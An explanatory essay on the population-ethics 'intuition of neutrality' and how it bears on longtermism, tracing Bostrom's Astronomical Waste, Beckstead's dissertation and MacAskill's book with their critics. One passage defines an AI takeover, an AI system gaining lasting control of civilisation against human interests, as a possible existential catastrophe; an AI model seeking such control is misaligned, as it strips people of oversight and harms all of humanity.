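# The Intuition of Neutrality and the Case for Longtermism and Reducing AI Existential Risk

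## The intuition of neutrality and Bostrom's 2003 argument

The intuition of neutrality is a claim in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people ever live and who they are. It holds that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world, in itself, neither better nor worse. Philosophers who think human extinction would be far worse than any other disaster usually point to the vast number of people who could live later. If the absence of those people is no loss, the main reason for this view fails. Whether the intuition is correct therefore matters a great deal for longtermism, whose strong form says that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. It also matters a great deal for the case for reducing risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), to the extent that this case rests on the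 far future.

Most people act on some version of the intuition of neutrality, which John Broome named. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed it as a slogan in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, illustrates the intuition with road safety. Safer roads save people from early deaths, many of the survivors go on to have children, and in time their descendants far outnumber the people saved. Yet economists who put a value on road safety leave out the descendants' well-being, and hardly anyone thinks this is a mistake. Broome argues that scarce resources cannot explain the omission, since people already alive use resources too and nobody concludes that we should stop keeping them alive. He thinks we care about the people who exist and have no natural interest in there being more of them.

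Narveson had worked out the reasoning earlier, in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Critics of utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should produce as much happiness as possible, had objected that it would oblige us to have as many happy children as we could. Narveson replied that a moral reason has to come from a change in somebody's happiness, and that being born does not make a happy child happier than before, because the child did not exist before. He imagined a king who promises his subjects, the Fervians, a great increase in their happiness, and then annexes a city of blissful Martians. Average happiness rises, but no Fervian is happier. On his view, there can still be good reasons to have children, such as the parents' joy or a society's need for workers, but those are benefits to other people. Narveson accepted the implication that a universe with people in it is not, as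 such, morally better than an empty one.

Broome's definition is stricter than the slogan. He compares two worlds that are alike except that one contains an extra person, and calls the addition neutral if neither world is better. This definition concerns how good the worlds are and leaves open what anyone ought to do. "Neutral" cannot mean "equally good". Suppose that Anna does not exist in world A, has a decent life in world B and a better one in world C, and that everyone else fares the same in all three. If B and C were each exactly as good as A, they would be as good as each other. But C is better than B, since it is better for Anna and worse for nobody. Neutrality therefore has to be a looser relation, in which neither world is better but the two are not exactly equal. Broome ultimately rejects the intuition because of what this looser relation implies, while Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome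 and the Intuition of Neutrality*, tries to save it.

Both philosophers speak of a neutral range of well-being, within which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse. Miserable lives fall below this range. It is less clear whether the range has an upper limit, so that an extraordinarily good life would improve the world.

### The rival views and the two kinds of risk

The view most directly opposed to neutrality is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being, summed over everyone who ever lives. Greaves's *Population axiology* expresses this total as the number of people multiplied by their average well-being. A world of ten billion people at well-being level 5 has a total of 50 billion, and a world of twenty billion at level 3 has a total of 60 billion, so the second world is better even though everyone in it is worse off than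 anyone in the first. Adding a person is neutral on this view only if her well-being is zero.

Person-affecting views give less weight, or none, to the well-being of people whose existence depends on our choice. For example, a government might have to choose between curing a thousand patients and paying a child allowance that leads to two thousand additional happy people being born. A strict person-affecting view ignores the well-being of the two thousand, while a moderate one gives it, say, a tenth of the usual weight.

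Few people are neutral about creating miserable lives. The procreation asymmetry is the claim that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is not good. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer describes a button that would create a man called Zeke, who would suffer for sixty years and never be happy. Pressing it would clearly be wrong. If Zeke would instead have sixty happy years, the asymmetry implies that we would have no reason to press the button for his sake.

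The two halves of the asymmetry do not fit together easily. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, points out that if coming into existence cannot benefit anyone, it presumably cannot harm anyone either, and then the objection to creating Zeke disappears as well. Narveson's 1967 answer was that we can break a duty only if we break it towards somebody. A childless couple leave no unhappy child, but a couple who have a child whose suffering they could have prevented have failed in their duty towards that child to prevent suffering. McMahan reads this as requiring a "complainant", an actual person for whom the act is worse. He adds that this requirement can support the asymmetry only if Narveson gives up his claim that being conceived is neither a benefit nor a harm.

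Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out and leaves no successors. Existential risk includes this and the risk of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An AI takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting control of civilisation against human interests, could leave billions of people alive in wretched conditions, and would then be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Neutrality concerns people who never come to exist, so it doesn't justify ignoring the suffering of people who do.

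### The argument of "Astronomical Waste"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made the best-known numerical case for caring about the billions of people not yet born. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins by observing that stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support worthwhile lives, so every year of delay in settling space has an opportunity cost, which Bostrom sets out to estimate.

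Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. The resources of each star could power some 10⁴² computing operations per second, using technology that he thinks others have already strongly argued is feasible. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated human minds running at the same time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for every second.

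Bostrom offers a separate calculation for readers who doubt that a computer could house a person. He assumes that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological human beings, somewhat more than the present population of the Earth. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people at once, and each second of delay would still lose over 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom's argument requires only that both be huge.

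Bostrom thinks that making sure humanity settles space at all matters more than settling it sooner, even though bringing settlement forward by one second would outweigh almost any act of charity. He compares the two by expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and then summed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. If the usable period is a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes one hundredth of it, and raising the probability of settling space by one percentage point gains as much expected value as that delay loses. Since the usable period is longer than a billion years, Bostrom can say that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

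The number of lives per star cancels out of this comparison. It makes no difference to the choice between speed and safety whether the supercluster could hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸, and the estimates matter only when safety competes with other good causes, such as medicine or famine relief. There too the numbers settle the question for anyone who accepts the total view. Reducing existential risk becomes, in Bostrom's phrase, "priority number one, two, three and four". (Later writers often use his title for the cost of never settling space, where he meant the cost of delay; the wiki entry *Astronomical waste* collects examples.)

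### The premise that neutrality removes

Bostrom's argument assumes less than its utilitarian wording suggests. It works equally well for someone who values friendship, character or beauty alongside pleasure, and it still holds if later goods are discounted somewhat. It does assume that the future lives would be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption. People commonly assume that present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life.

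Bostrom's argument depends on the premise that a good life which never begins is a loss, which the intuition of neutrality denies. Someone can accept all the astronomy, count everyone's well-being equally regardless of when they live, and still find nothing to regret in the missing 10³⁸ lives, because nobody is deprived of them. But if the neutral range had an upper limit, part of the argument would survive. The absence of any future lives good enough to lie above the range would count as a loss, and one would expect a technologically mature civilisation to contain such lives. Neutrality rules out the whole loss only if the range has no upper limit.

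Bostrom also considers a version of utilitarianism on which our obligations are primarily to people who exist now and people who will come to exist. On this view, extinction is bad only because it makes actual lives worse. Sudden extinction would cut off an average of, say, 40 years from each of about six billion lives, or 240 billion life-years. (Today's population of over eight billion raises the total by about a third, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Bostrom ranks this loss with world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk is then "a very important but not completely dominating concern", and where a person should put her efforts depends on detailed calculations of where she can do the most good.

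Under the intuition of neutrality, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point saves 2.4 billion expected life-years, as much as saving 60 million people from dying 40 years early. That would be an extraordinary achievement by ordinary standards. On the total view, using only the biological estimate and a billion years of settlement, the same reduction is worth about 10³⁰ life-years, more than 10²⁰ times as much. The total view can therefore recommend work on existential risk even when the chance of success is minute. With 240 billion life-years at stake, as under neutrality, the case for this work depends heavily on how likely it is to succeed and what it costs.

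In a footnote, Bostrom explains why including "people who will come to exist" brings almost no one from future generations back into consideration. A person's date of birth is irrelevant in principle, and if our actions could make a particular future person better off, that would count. But any action with a significant effect on the future also changes when couples conceive, so different sperm fertilise different eggs and different people come into existence. Two policies would therefore lead to different people living in the 23rd century, and neither group would be better or worse off than it would otherwise have been. Bostrom's one exception is foetuses and fertilised eggs, which may become persons whose lives we can already influence.

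This reasoning comes from Derek Parfit, who used it as an objection to person-affecting moralities. As McMahan explains, it implies that a policy that leaves people two centuries from now with much poorer lives harms none of them, as long as their lives are still worth living. Bostrom applies the reasoning but doesn't use it to object to person-affecting moralities.

### Enormous stakes for people now alive

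The figure of 40 years assumes that nobody alive today will live long enough to enjoy the resources of space. Bostrom thinks this is too confident, because medicine might halt and reverse ageing, or a technological "singularity", a sudden and radical acceleration of progress, might arrive within our lifetimes. Since technological forecasts have a poor record, he thinks it would be unwarranted to give such possibilities a probability below about 1%. Those who survived might enjoy perhaps billions of years of subjective experience. A 1% chance of a billion years is worth 10 million years per person in expectation, compared with the 40 years that extinction would otherwise take from each. The stakes are therefore astronomical again, even when we count only people alive today.

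This argument works only if the benefit of extra resources and lifespan to a single person does not level off. Bostrom concedes that the benefit of money does level off, noting that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But Bostrom replies that future technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and that it is "by no means clear" that the value of these must fall sharply beyond some point.

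That is weak support for such a large conclusion. It shows that the assumption could be true, but the argument requires it to hold across lifespans that nobody has experienced. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If no lifespan could be worth more to a person than 4,000 ordinary years, a 1% chance of the most valuable lifespan is worth 40 years, which only doubles the original stake. If the limit is 1,000 years, the chance adds only ten. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, allows that most people's actual preferences may show diminishing returns to added years, although he rejects the idea that a life is full at about seventy. The argument also relies on multiplying a small probability by an immense prize and acting on the product, which some people will refuse to do even for their own benefit.

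Even granting the assumption, a person-affecting view does not have the same practical implications as the total view. Humanity's survival is not enough, because the people who exist now must also survive, and they are ageing. Speed therefore becomes a goal in its own right, and someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone. Suppose that a delay of a hundred years would reduce existential risk by one percentage point. On the total view, the delay would be well worth accepting, since a reduction of that size would justify waiting ten million years. But it would be terrible for people now alive, because nearly all of them would die before the benefits arrived.

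## Beckstead's 2013 case against discounting "extra" people

Bostrom worked out what follows from a person-affecting view but did not argue that such views are mistaken. Beckstead (2013) argued that they are in his Rutgers University doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. His main thesis is that the most important thing we can do, in expectation, is to improve civilisation's long-run trajectory, meaning the course our descendants' development takes over a future that may last trillions of years. This includes both whether there is a future and how well it goes, so the thesis is broader than a claim about extinction.

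Beckstead values the future by dividing history into long periods, such as centuries, scoring each by what happens in it, and adding up the scores. He thinks there is at least a one in ten thousand chance that civilisation lasts 100 trillion years, which alone gives an expected 10 billion years. The sum is large only if good periods have positive scores. Beckstead calls this assumption Additionality: a period in which people live good lives in a well-organised society is better than a period in which nothing of value happens. Someone who is neutral about every additional person will normally deny this, because for them a century of good lives is no better than an empty one.

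Beckstead's fourth chapter defends the assumption against person-affecting views. He calls the people whose well-being these views discount or ignore "extra", and distinguishes four ways to identify them. Take Anna again, who does not exist in world A, has a decent life in B and has a better one in C. For a presentist, extra people are those who do not exist yet, so Anna is extra in every comparison. For an actualist, they are people who will never exist, so Anna is extra only if we choose A. For a necessitarian, they are people whose existence depends on the choice. Since A is one of the options, Anna is extra even when we compare B with C, and a strict necessitarian has no reason to prefer C, where she is better off. Comparativism avoids this result by considering two outcomes at a time. Anna is extra when we compare A with B, but not when we compare B with C, because she exists in both.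 Of the four views, comparativism comes closest to neutrality as Broome defines it.

Each of the four can be strict or moderate, and symmetric or asymmetric. On an asymmetric version, people whose lives are not worth living never count as extra, so their misery always has full weight. Beckstead defends an unrestricted view, on which nobody is extra. The total view is the simplest example.

### The Person-Affecting Argument

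The main theoretical argument for person-affecting views has two premises. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Suppose a couple could have a happy child, with no net effect on anyone else. On these premises, the birth would not be better for the child or for anyone else, so it would not make the outcome better.

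Beckstead traces this argument to Narveson's 1967 paper and grants that its premises are attractive. The first premise explains why there seems to be nothing good about making a society more equal by harming the well-off and helping no one. The second rests on Broome's point that if the child had never lived, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse.

Beckstead replies that the argument has a false implication. Parfit's Wretched Child would live for only a few years, in pain that nobody could wholly relieve. Broome's reasoning works equally well with "better" and "worse" swapped, so existence cannot be worse for this child than non-existence. The birth is then worse for nobody, and by the first premise it does not make the outcome worse, though it clearly does. McMahan raised a similar objection against Narveson in 1981.

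A defender of the asymmetry might appeal to the idea of a complainant, which McMahan found in Narveson, since only the Wretched Child could ever complain. Beckstead answers that a happy child, once born, is a beneficiary, and he sees no theoretical reason to count complaints but not benefits. Suppose option A gives Bob 5 units of well-being and Tom 15, while option B gives Bob 20 and Tom 10. Bob can complain of losing 15 units under A, and Tom can complain of losing 5 under B, so counting complaints favours B. Counting gains favours B by the same margin, because Bob gains 15 under B and Tom gains 5 under A. When the same people exist either way, the two methods can agree every time, so ordinary cases give no reason to prefer counting complaints.

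This removes one argument for neutrality but not the intuition itself, because a person may simply find it obvious that misery is bad in a way that the absence of happiness is not. Beckstead doubts that the intuition is robust. He believes that many people, perhaps most, would call it good in itself to have children who live meaningful lives, though this is his impression, not a survey result. He relies mainly on particular cases.

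### Cases about risk and extinction

In the Risk-Averse Mother, a woman can have either a child with a 99.99% chance of a flourishing life and a 0.01% chance of a life not worth living, or a child whose life is certain to be exactly neutral. On a strict asymmetric view, the second option is better because the first has a possible downside and no possible upside, but this conclusion is very hard to believe.

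The defender could apply the asymmetry to the child's overall prospects, so that creating someone with good prospects is neutral and only bad prospects count against it. Beckstead objects that it would then be neutral to do something that could turn out badly but could not turn out well. He also changes the case so that each possible outcome involves a different child. No single child then has good prospects, so this reply no longer applies.

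In Voluntary Extinction, everyone decides to have no children, nobody is upset about it, and everybody is slightly better off. On a strict person-affecting view, this is an improvement. Beckstead, following his supervisor Larry Temkin, thinks it would be bad.

Narveson would presumably disagree, given his view of the empty universe. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) takes a contractualist approach, which asks whether we could justify an act to each person it affects. She argues that contractualists can object to extinction only on the grounds of existing people's pain and death or their psychological traumas. Voluntary Extinction involves neither. She and Beckstead could both be right, since her claim is about what would be wrong and his is about what would be bad. But a reader who shares her contractualism will probably find the case less clear than Beckstead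 does.

Mostly Good or Extinction is more damaging. In one future, nearly everyone has an excellent life, but a very small percentage of people have a disease so painful that their lives are not worth living. In the other, there are no people. On a strict asymmetric view, the miserable lives count and the excellent ones do not, so extinction is better no matter how good or numerous the excellent lives are.

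The same reasoning applies to any realistic long future. If space held the 10²³ people of Bostrom's lower estimate and one in a million were miserable, there would be 10¹⁷ miserable people at any time. For someone who simply adds up the misery, the happy lives would do nothing to offset it. Under the procreation asymmetry, the stakes of the far future are therefore still astronomical, but extinction is the better outcome, apart from the harm to people already alive.

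### The choice of a weight

Moderate views avoid these results if there are enough good lives, because even a small weight then adds up to a lot. But Beckstead argues that no weight works well in every case.

Parfit's Medical Programmes case is a reason to give extra people a high weight. A government can afford one of two screening programmes. The first tests pregnant women for a condition that will disable their children unless doctors treat it. The second tests women who intend to conceive, and advises those with a different condition to wait two months, until it disappears. Either programme means 1,000 fewer disabled children, and the two seem equally good. But women who wait will have different children from those they would otherwise have had. On most person-affecting views, the second programme's healthy children are therefore extra, which makes the first programme better. Even if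 the first prevented only 500 disabilities and the second prevented 1,000, the first would be better at any weight below 50%.

Sight or Paid Pregnancy is the strongest case against Beckstead's view, and it is a reason to set the weight on extra people low. A philanthropist can pay either for surgery that restores the sight of ten blind people or for couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. On an unrestricted view, the philanthropist could reason that paying for the births is better because the ten children will gain sight and everything else in a good life. Beckstead concedes that this is implausible and hard to avoid without a person-affecting view. He defends unrestricted views only by comparison, claiming that such results are "not as hard to believe" as those of their rivals. A weight of about 50% does not help much, since the births could still come out better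 than the surgery, and the first screening programme would still be about twice as good as the second.

A low weight, such as 5%, leads to a dilemma. If the view is symmetric, the misery of extra people shrinks as well. Creating a Wretched Child whose life is worth −100 then counts as a loss of 5, so it would be better than letting an existing person suffer a loss of 6. If the view is asymmetric, the mother's problem returns. Suppose that her child has a 95% chance of a life worth 100 and a 5% chance of a life worth −100. The good life counts at one twentieth of its value and the bad one counts in full:

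0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25

The gamble is therefore worse than a guaranteed neutral life, which is worth 0. Without the discount, the gamble would be worth 90. By the same calculation, a society in which 95% of people flourish and 5% have bad lives is worse than no society.

This example is sensitive to small changes in the weight, and a weight of 6% makes the result positive. A parent could also reasonably refuse a one-in-twenty chance of a life worth −100, which is as bad as a flourishing life is good. In general, with a weight of *w*, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the bad life is below *w*/(1 + *w*), which is about 4.8% for a weight of 5% and 50% for the total view. People who think that misery matters far more than happiness may accept a threshold well below 50%.

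Beckstead judges the views by comparing how each one fares across all the cases. He told Muehlhauser in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* that moral intuitions are often inconsistent, so a few counterexamples are not enough to reject a theory. Unrestricted views do best in his comparison, though he admits that a selection of cases can bias the result. In a later post, *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, he calls his objections to person-affecting views "fatal". The dissertation supports a milder judgement, that unrestricted views have fewer and less serious problems.

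### What a 1% weight leaves in place

Beckstead adds that even on a moderate view that gave extra people a weight of only 1%, shaping the far future would be "very important". In the interview with Muehlhauser, he says that among person-affecting views, only a strict one could plausibly rebut the case that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important.

The arithmetic supports Beckstead on the question of size. Bostrom's lower estimate gave a gap between the total view and neutrality of a factor of more than 10²⁰. Giving extra people a weight of 1% reduces it only to a factor of more than 10¹⁸. To close the gap, the weight would have to be below one part in 10²⁰, and it is hard to see why anyone would choose such a number except to get that result.

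Suppose an asymmetric view gives good extra lives a weight *w* of 1% and bad ones full weight. The threshold of *w*/(1 + *w*) is then just under 1%, so if more than about 1% of future lives were as bad as the rest were good, humanity's long survival would count as a loss, however large the future. Improving the trajectory would still matter enormously, so Beckstead's main thesis would hold, but it would no longer be an argument for preventing extinction. That argument requires either a symmetric view, which has trouble with the Wretched Child, or confidence that misery will be very rare.

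### Whether extinction is astronomically bad

Unrestricted views have the most plausible implications about extinction, and Beckstead infers that any better theory we find later will probably have similar implications about the far future. This inference is weaker than the cases themselves, because agreeing that Voluntary Extinction would be bad does not commit someone to a view about how bad it would be, or why. In another of his cases, terrorists release a virus that makes everyone infertile, and Beckstead describes the result as a great loss, in itself, because human civilisation ends. But one civilisation ends whether it has a billion members or 10²³, so this reason does not imply that the loss grows with the number of people.

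*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) sets out an alternative to the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives. On this view, humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) explains that Frick compares humanity in this respect to wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures. Someone who values tigers as a species wants them to survive, but need not think that ten million tigers would be a thousand times better than ten thousand. A person can value humanity in the same way and still be neutral about each additional life.

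In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) appeals to what we already care about. Many of us love humanity and would be distressed by its destruction. We also value friendship, singing and jokes, which would disappear with it. Much of what we do would lose value if nobody came after us, and Scheffler thinks this dependence gives us reasons of reciprocity towards later generations. Toby Handfield, writing on how our species should end, similarly thinks the main reasons for prolonging its existence come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. These reasons do not grow with the number of people who could live later.

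In her review of Scheffler's book, Greaves objects that love and valuing describe the fact that we care but don't explain why we should. If the reason is that future people matter, she argues, Scheffler's reasons become the broadly utilitarian ones he wanted an alternative to. If the reason is that our own lives go better, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to dwell on this when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. It is fair to ask for a justification, but Frick's appeal to final value would provide one without counting lives. Calling the second answer grotesque assumes that the missing happiness is a loss, which a defender of neutrality denies.

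A harder problem for this defence is that even a value that does not grow with population might grow with how long humanity survives. If every further century of human existence adds as much as the last, Beckstead's 10 billion expected years amount to 100 million centuries, and survival is astronomically valuable again. Defenders of neutrality therefore have to deny that the value accumulates this way.

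Beckstead objects to limits on value with a case in which scientists discover that vast numbers of people once flourished in an inaccessible region of spacetime, and world leaders conclude that protecting the Earth from asteroids now matters less. That conclusion is absurd, which counts against the view that the total good in the universe has a ceiling. The objection has little force against Frick or Scheffler, since discovering happy strangers is no reason to care less about humanity.

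Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, proves that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone, whatever the facts about the future, means giving up at least one principle that is hard to deny, such as that it makes no difference which person has which level of well-being, or that "better than" is transitive. To extend several of these results to extinction risk, Wilkinson adds the principle that improving an outcome and also adding one person with an extremely good life makes the result at least as good as before. Someone who follows Broome in denying that "neutral" means "equally good" can reject this principle. Wilkinson's results are therefore a stronger objection to dismissing the quality of future lives than to being neutral about their number.

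## MacAskill's case against neutrality in 2022, and the replies

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a leading figure in the effective altruism movement, brought the dispute to a general audience in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He bases longtermism on the premises that future people count, that there could be a lot of them, and that we can make their lives go better. Setiya notes in *The New Moral Mathematics* that if humanity lasts another million years, as a typical mammal species does, at a tenth of its present population, 8 trillion more people will live. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 8 million lives in expectation, if making it possible for someone to be born counts as saving a life.

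MacAskill takes up that proviso in his eighth chapter, "Is It Good to Make Happy People?". Beckstead had mostly compared neutrality with its rivals case by case and found it worse overall, while MacAskill tries to show that it is untenable. Plant (2023) complains in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* that the chapter dismisses neutrality quickly, without first explaining why anyone would hold it.

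### Miserable lives and fragile identities

Nearly everyone agrees that it is bad to create a life of suffering. MacAskill thinks that any argument for this would equally support the claim that it is good to create a flourishing life. Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, points out that this is too strong. Someone may hold that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, but that the absence of happiness is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Or they may follow Epicurus and think of happiness as freedom from craving and frustration. On this view, a new person can fall short of that freedom but never rise above it, so creating her can be bad for her and is at best neutral.

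In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) replies to McMahan with a more exact defence of the asymmetry. She grants that a happy child who is never born suffers a loss. But on her "loss distinction thesis", a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's loss therefore counts, because she exists in the outcome that is bad for her, while the happy child's does not, because it occurs only in the outcome where she never exists. This position is consistent, which is enough to answer MacAskill's claim about "any argument". It is less clear that it gives anyone a new reason to accept the asymmetry, since Roberts agrees that anyone who rejects the happy half of the asymmetry must also reject her thesis.

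MacAskill also appeals directly to intuition. He imagines some happy children whose happiness continues through rewarding lives, and finds it intuitive that the world is at least a little better because they exist. Vinding objects that these children already exist, so a reader may be responding to the value of their lives continuing, which a defender of neutrality accepts.

The survey evidence is mixed. MacAskill cites a study by Caviola and colleagues whose participants were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. Vinding notes that participants in the same study required, on average, at least three happy people for every unhappy one to consider a population better than none. In a pilot that asked 172 people about pushing a button to create a new world, the median ratio required was 100 to one. One of the researchers replied with another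 pilot, in which people rated creating a happy person at 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and creating an unhappy one at 1.4. He or she warned against strong conclusions, however, because the wording made so much difference.

MacAskill next argues from Parfit's observation that almost any policy changes which people are later conceived, and so benefits no particular future person. According to Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, the argument is that neutrality then implies that all long-term interventions are equally worthwhile. Wolfendale replies that we can have obligations to whoever comes after us without having them to particular individuals. Plant uses the same observation against longtermism. If a policy means that Bob will be born instead of Angela, it has not made anyone's life go better, so MacAskill's third premise, as stated, looks false.

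The argument is good against strict person-affecting views, but it doesn't refute neutrality as Broome defines it, because his definition leaves open how to compare two worlds that have the same number of people but not the same people. A defender of neutrality can therefore say that it is better for a very happy Bob to exist than a less happy Angela, and still deny that it is better for either of them to exist than for neither to exist.

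### The migraine case and greedy neutrality

MacAskill's other argument adapts Broome's reasoning, presented earlier as the case of Anna. A woman with a vitamin deficiency can have no child, conceive now and have a child who will suffer from migraines, or take supplements first and have a child who won't. If adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before, each birth is exactly as good as having no child, so the two births are equally good. But having the child without migraines is obviously better.

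Wolfendale thinks this overlooks the possibility of a conditional obligation to have a child who will not get migraines if you have a child at all. That is sensible advice for the couple, but the argument is about which outcome is better, and someone who is neutral still has to say which of the equalities is false. Setiya denies that either birth is exactly as good as having no child. He suggests that having a child is "on a par" with staying childless, as being a philosopher is with being a poet. Neither career is better than the other, but higher pay can still make a philosopher's career better. Similarly, both births can be on a par with childlessness while one is better than the other. The migraine argument therefore defeats neutrality only if "neutral" means "equally good", a reading that Broome had already ruled out in 2005.

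Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, explains why he rejects the looser reading too. It makes neutrality "greedy", by which he means that a supposedly neutral addition can cancel out a real harm. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, gives an example with numbers, taken from Rabinowicz:

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 4 | – |
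| Addition | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Levelled | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Addition differs from Start only by an extra person in the neutral range, so it is not worse than Start. Levelled is better than Addition, because the same three people have more well-being in total and share it equally. Levelled therefore cannot be worse than Start, since Addition would then be worse than Start too. Yet the second person has one unit less well-being in Levelled than in Start, and the only other change is an addition that was meant to be neutral. Broome thinks a bad thing plus a neutral thing should be bad overall.

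In the same way, a gain can fail to make an outcome better. Suppose we begin with only the first two people, both at level 3. Levelled only adds a third person, so it is not better than this starting point. Addition is worse than Levelled, so it cannot be better than the starting point either, even though it benefits the second person and harms nobody.

Broome's main example is climate change. He cites an estimate that, on a pessimistic emissions path, it will be killing around 7 million people a year by 2100. It will also raise or lower the number of people who ever live, probably by a lot. If that change in population is greedily neutral, it cancels out the badness of the deaths, and Steele quotes Broome's conclusion that we would have to call global warming "probably not bad, but neutral".

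Steele applies the same reasoning to extinction. Compared with extinction, world peace followed by a long and flourishing future would be a huge gain for the people alive now, but it would also add trillions of people, so the two outcomes are plausibly incomparable. This is a problem for anyone who hoped neutrality would remove only future people from the case against extinction. In Bostrom's calculation, the living would still lose 240 billion life-years, but on the greedy reading even that loss may not make extinction the worse outcome.

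Neutrality also does not protect people alive today from sacrifice. Steele argues that if we compare populations of the same size by their total well-being, enough extra lives barely worth living can offset any loss to present people. The total view implies that the result is better, and greedy neutrality implies that it is not worse. She thinks critics of longtermism would do better to question whether we ever face such choices in practice.

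Rabinowicz accepts that neutrality is greedy but denies that this is a serious fault. On his account, two outcomes are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either. Someone could then reasonably accept the second person's loss for the sake of the third person's life, and someone else could reasonably refuse. This position is coherent, but it gives up much of what made neutrality attractive. Economists who leave descendants out when they value road safety would have to admit that those lives can change their conclusions.

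### Utopia and the barren rock

Setiya argues that MacAskill's moral revolution rests on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics, and that if neutrality is right, small risks of extinction do not outweigh everything else. He revisits Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Longtermists think the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents trillions of births. Setiya thinks many people would disagree and see the greater difference between peace and the first war. In a talk for Long Now Boston in December 2022, he proposed that we care about "the continuation of the human story", which still has injustices and ignorance to overcome, rather than the number of lives. His view is close to that of Frick, who values humanity's survival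 for its own sake.

He also rejects the total view because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with good lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Richard Chappell replies that neutrality does not solve the problem, because it implies that utopia is no better than either the larger population or a barren rock.

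The second half of this reply follows from greediness. Adding a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living to a utopia is neutral. If enough people are added, then moving everyone to a level slightly above theirs, but still drab, raises total well-being. Someone who compares equal-sized populations by their totals must call this an improvement, so the drab world is not worse than the utopia. The total view at least ranks utopia above the rock.

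Some defenders of neutrality accept this implication about an empty universe. Narveson did so in 1967, and Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, offers two cases to support it. In Utopian Extinction, humanity has achieved everything it could in art, science and exploration, everyone is content, and all agree to have no more children. Bramble sees nothing to regret. In Happiness Wand, you can create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe so remote that nobody will ever visit or contact them. He thinks you do nothing bad if you put the wand down. He suggests that ordinary extinction strikes us as bad because it is extraordinarily sad, and we mistake its sadness for badness.

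Utopian Extinction is well designed because it removes the unfinished business that Setiya cares about and leaves only the missing lives. The wand is less persuasive, because a person who puts it down may be blameless even if the universe would have been better with the trillions in it, and it is hard to keep these judgements apart. Chappell's point about the drab population is stronger than his point about the rock, since it doesn't depend on a particular reaction to empty worlds. Someone who adopts neutrality to escape the Repugnant Conclusion still cannot call utopia better than the drab population.

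### Whether a bigger civilisation is better

After rejecting neutrality, MacAskill argues for the total view. Because he is uncertain about population ethics, he ends up with a slightly different view, with a "low but positive critical level". On this view, a new life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds a small threshold. If the threshold is 1, a life at level 10 adds 9, and a life at level 0.5 makes the world slightly worse. Plant remarks that a threshold this low makes the view practically identical to the total view. In a passage that Bramble quotes, MacAskill concludes that if future people are well enough off, doubling the length or size of civilisation makes it twice as good.

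He has since expressed doubts about this. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025) in March 2025, he imagined a near-ideal society that never leaves the solar system and lasts five billion years. He then considered swapping it for a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a similar society 20 times the size. If twice the size is twice as good, the gamble has twice the expected value (0.1 × 20 = 2), but MacAskill finds taking it problematic. He thinks the alternatives have serious problems too, and that longtermism holds even if value grows more slowly than population.

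Plant argues that neutrality would be "a severe challenge to longtermism", because we would be indifferent to whether happy future generations come about. He thinks the premise "future people count" hides a more doubtful one, that hypothetical people count. MacAskill concedes part of this in his book, where he allows that someone who accepts neutrality might think it much more important for the future to be good than long, and would not regard the absence of future generations as a loss in itself. The disagreement is therefore about practice. Plant is right that neutrality challenges the priority of preventing extinction for the sake of future people, but it is a weaker challenge to improving a future that will happen anyway.

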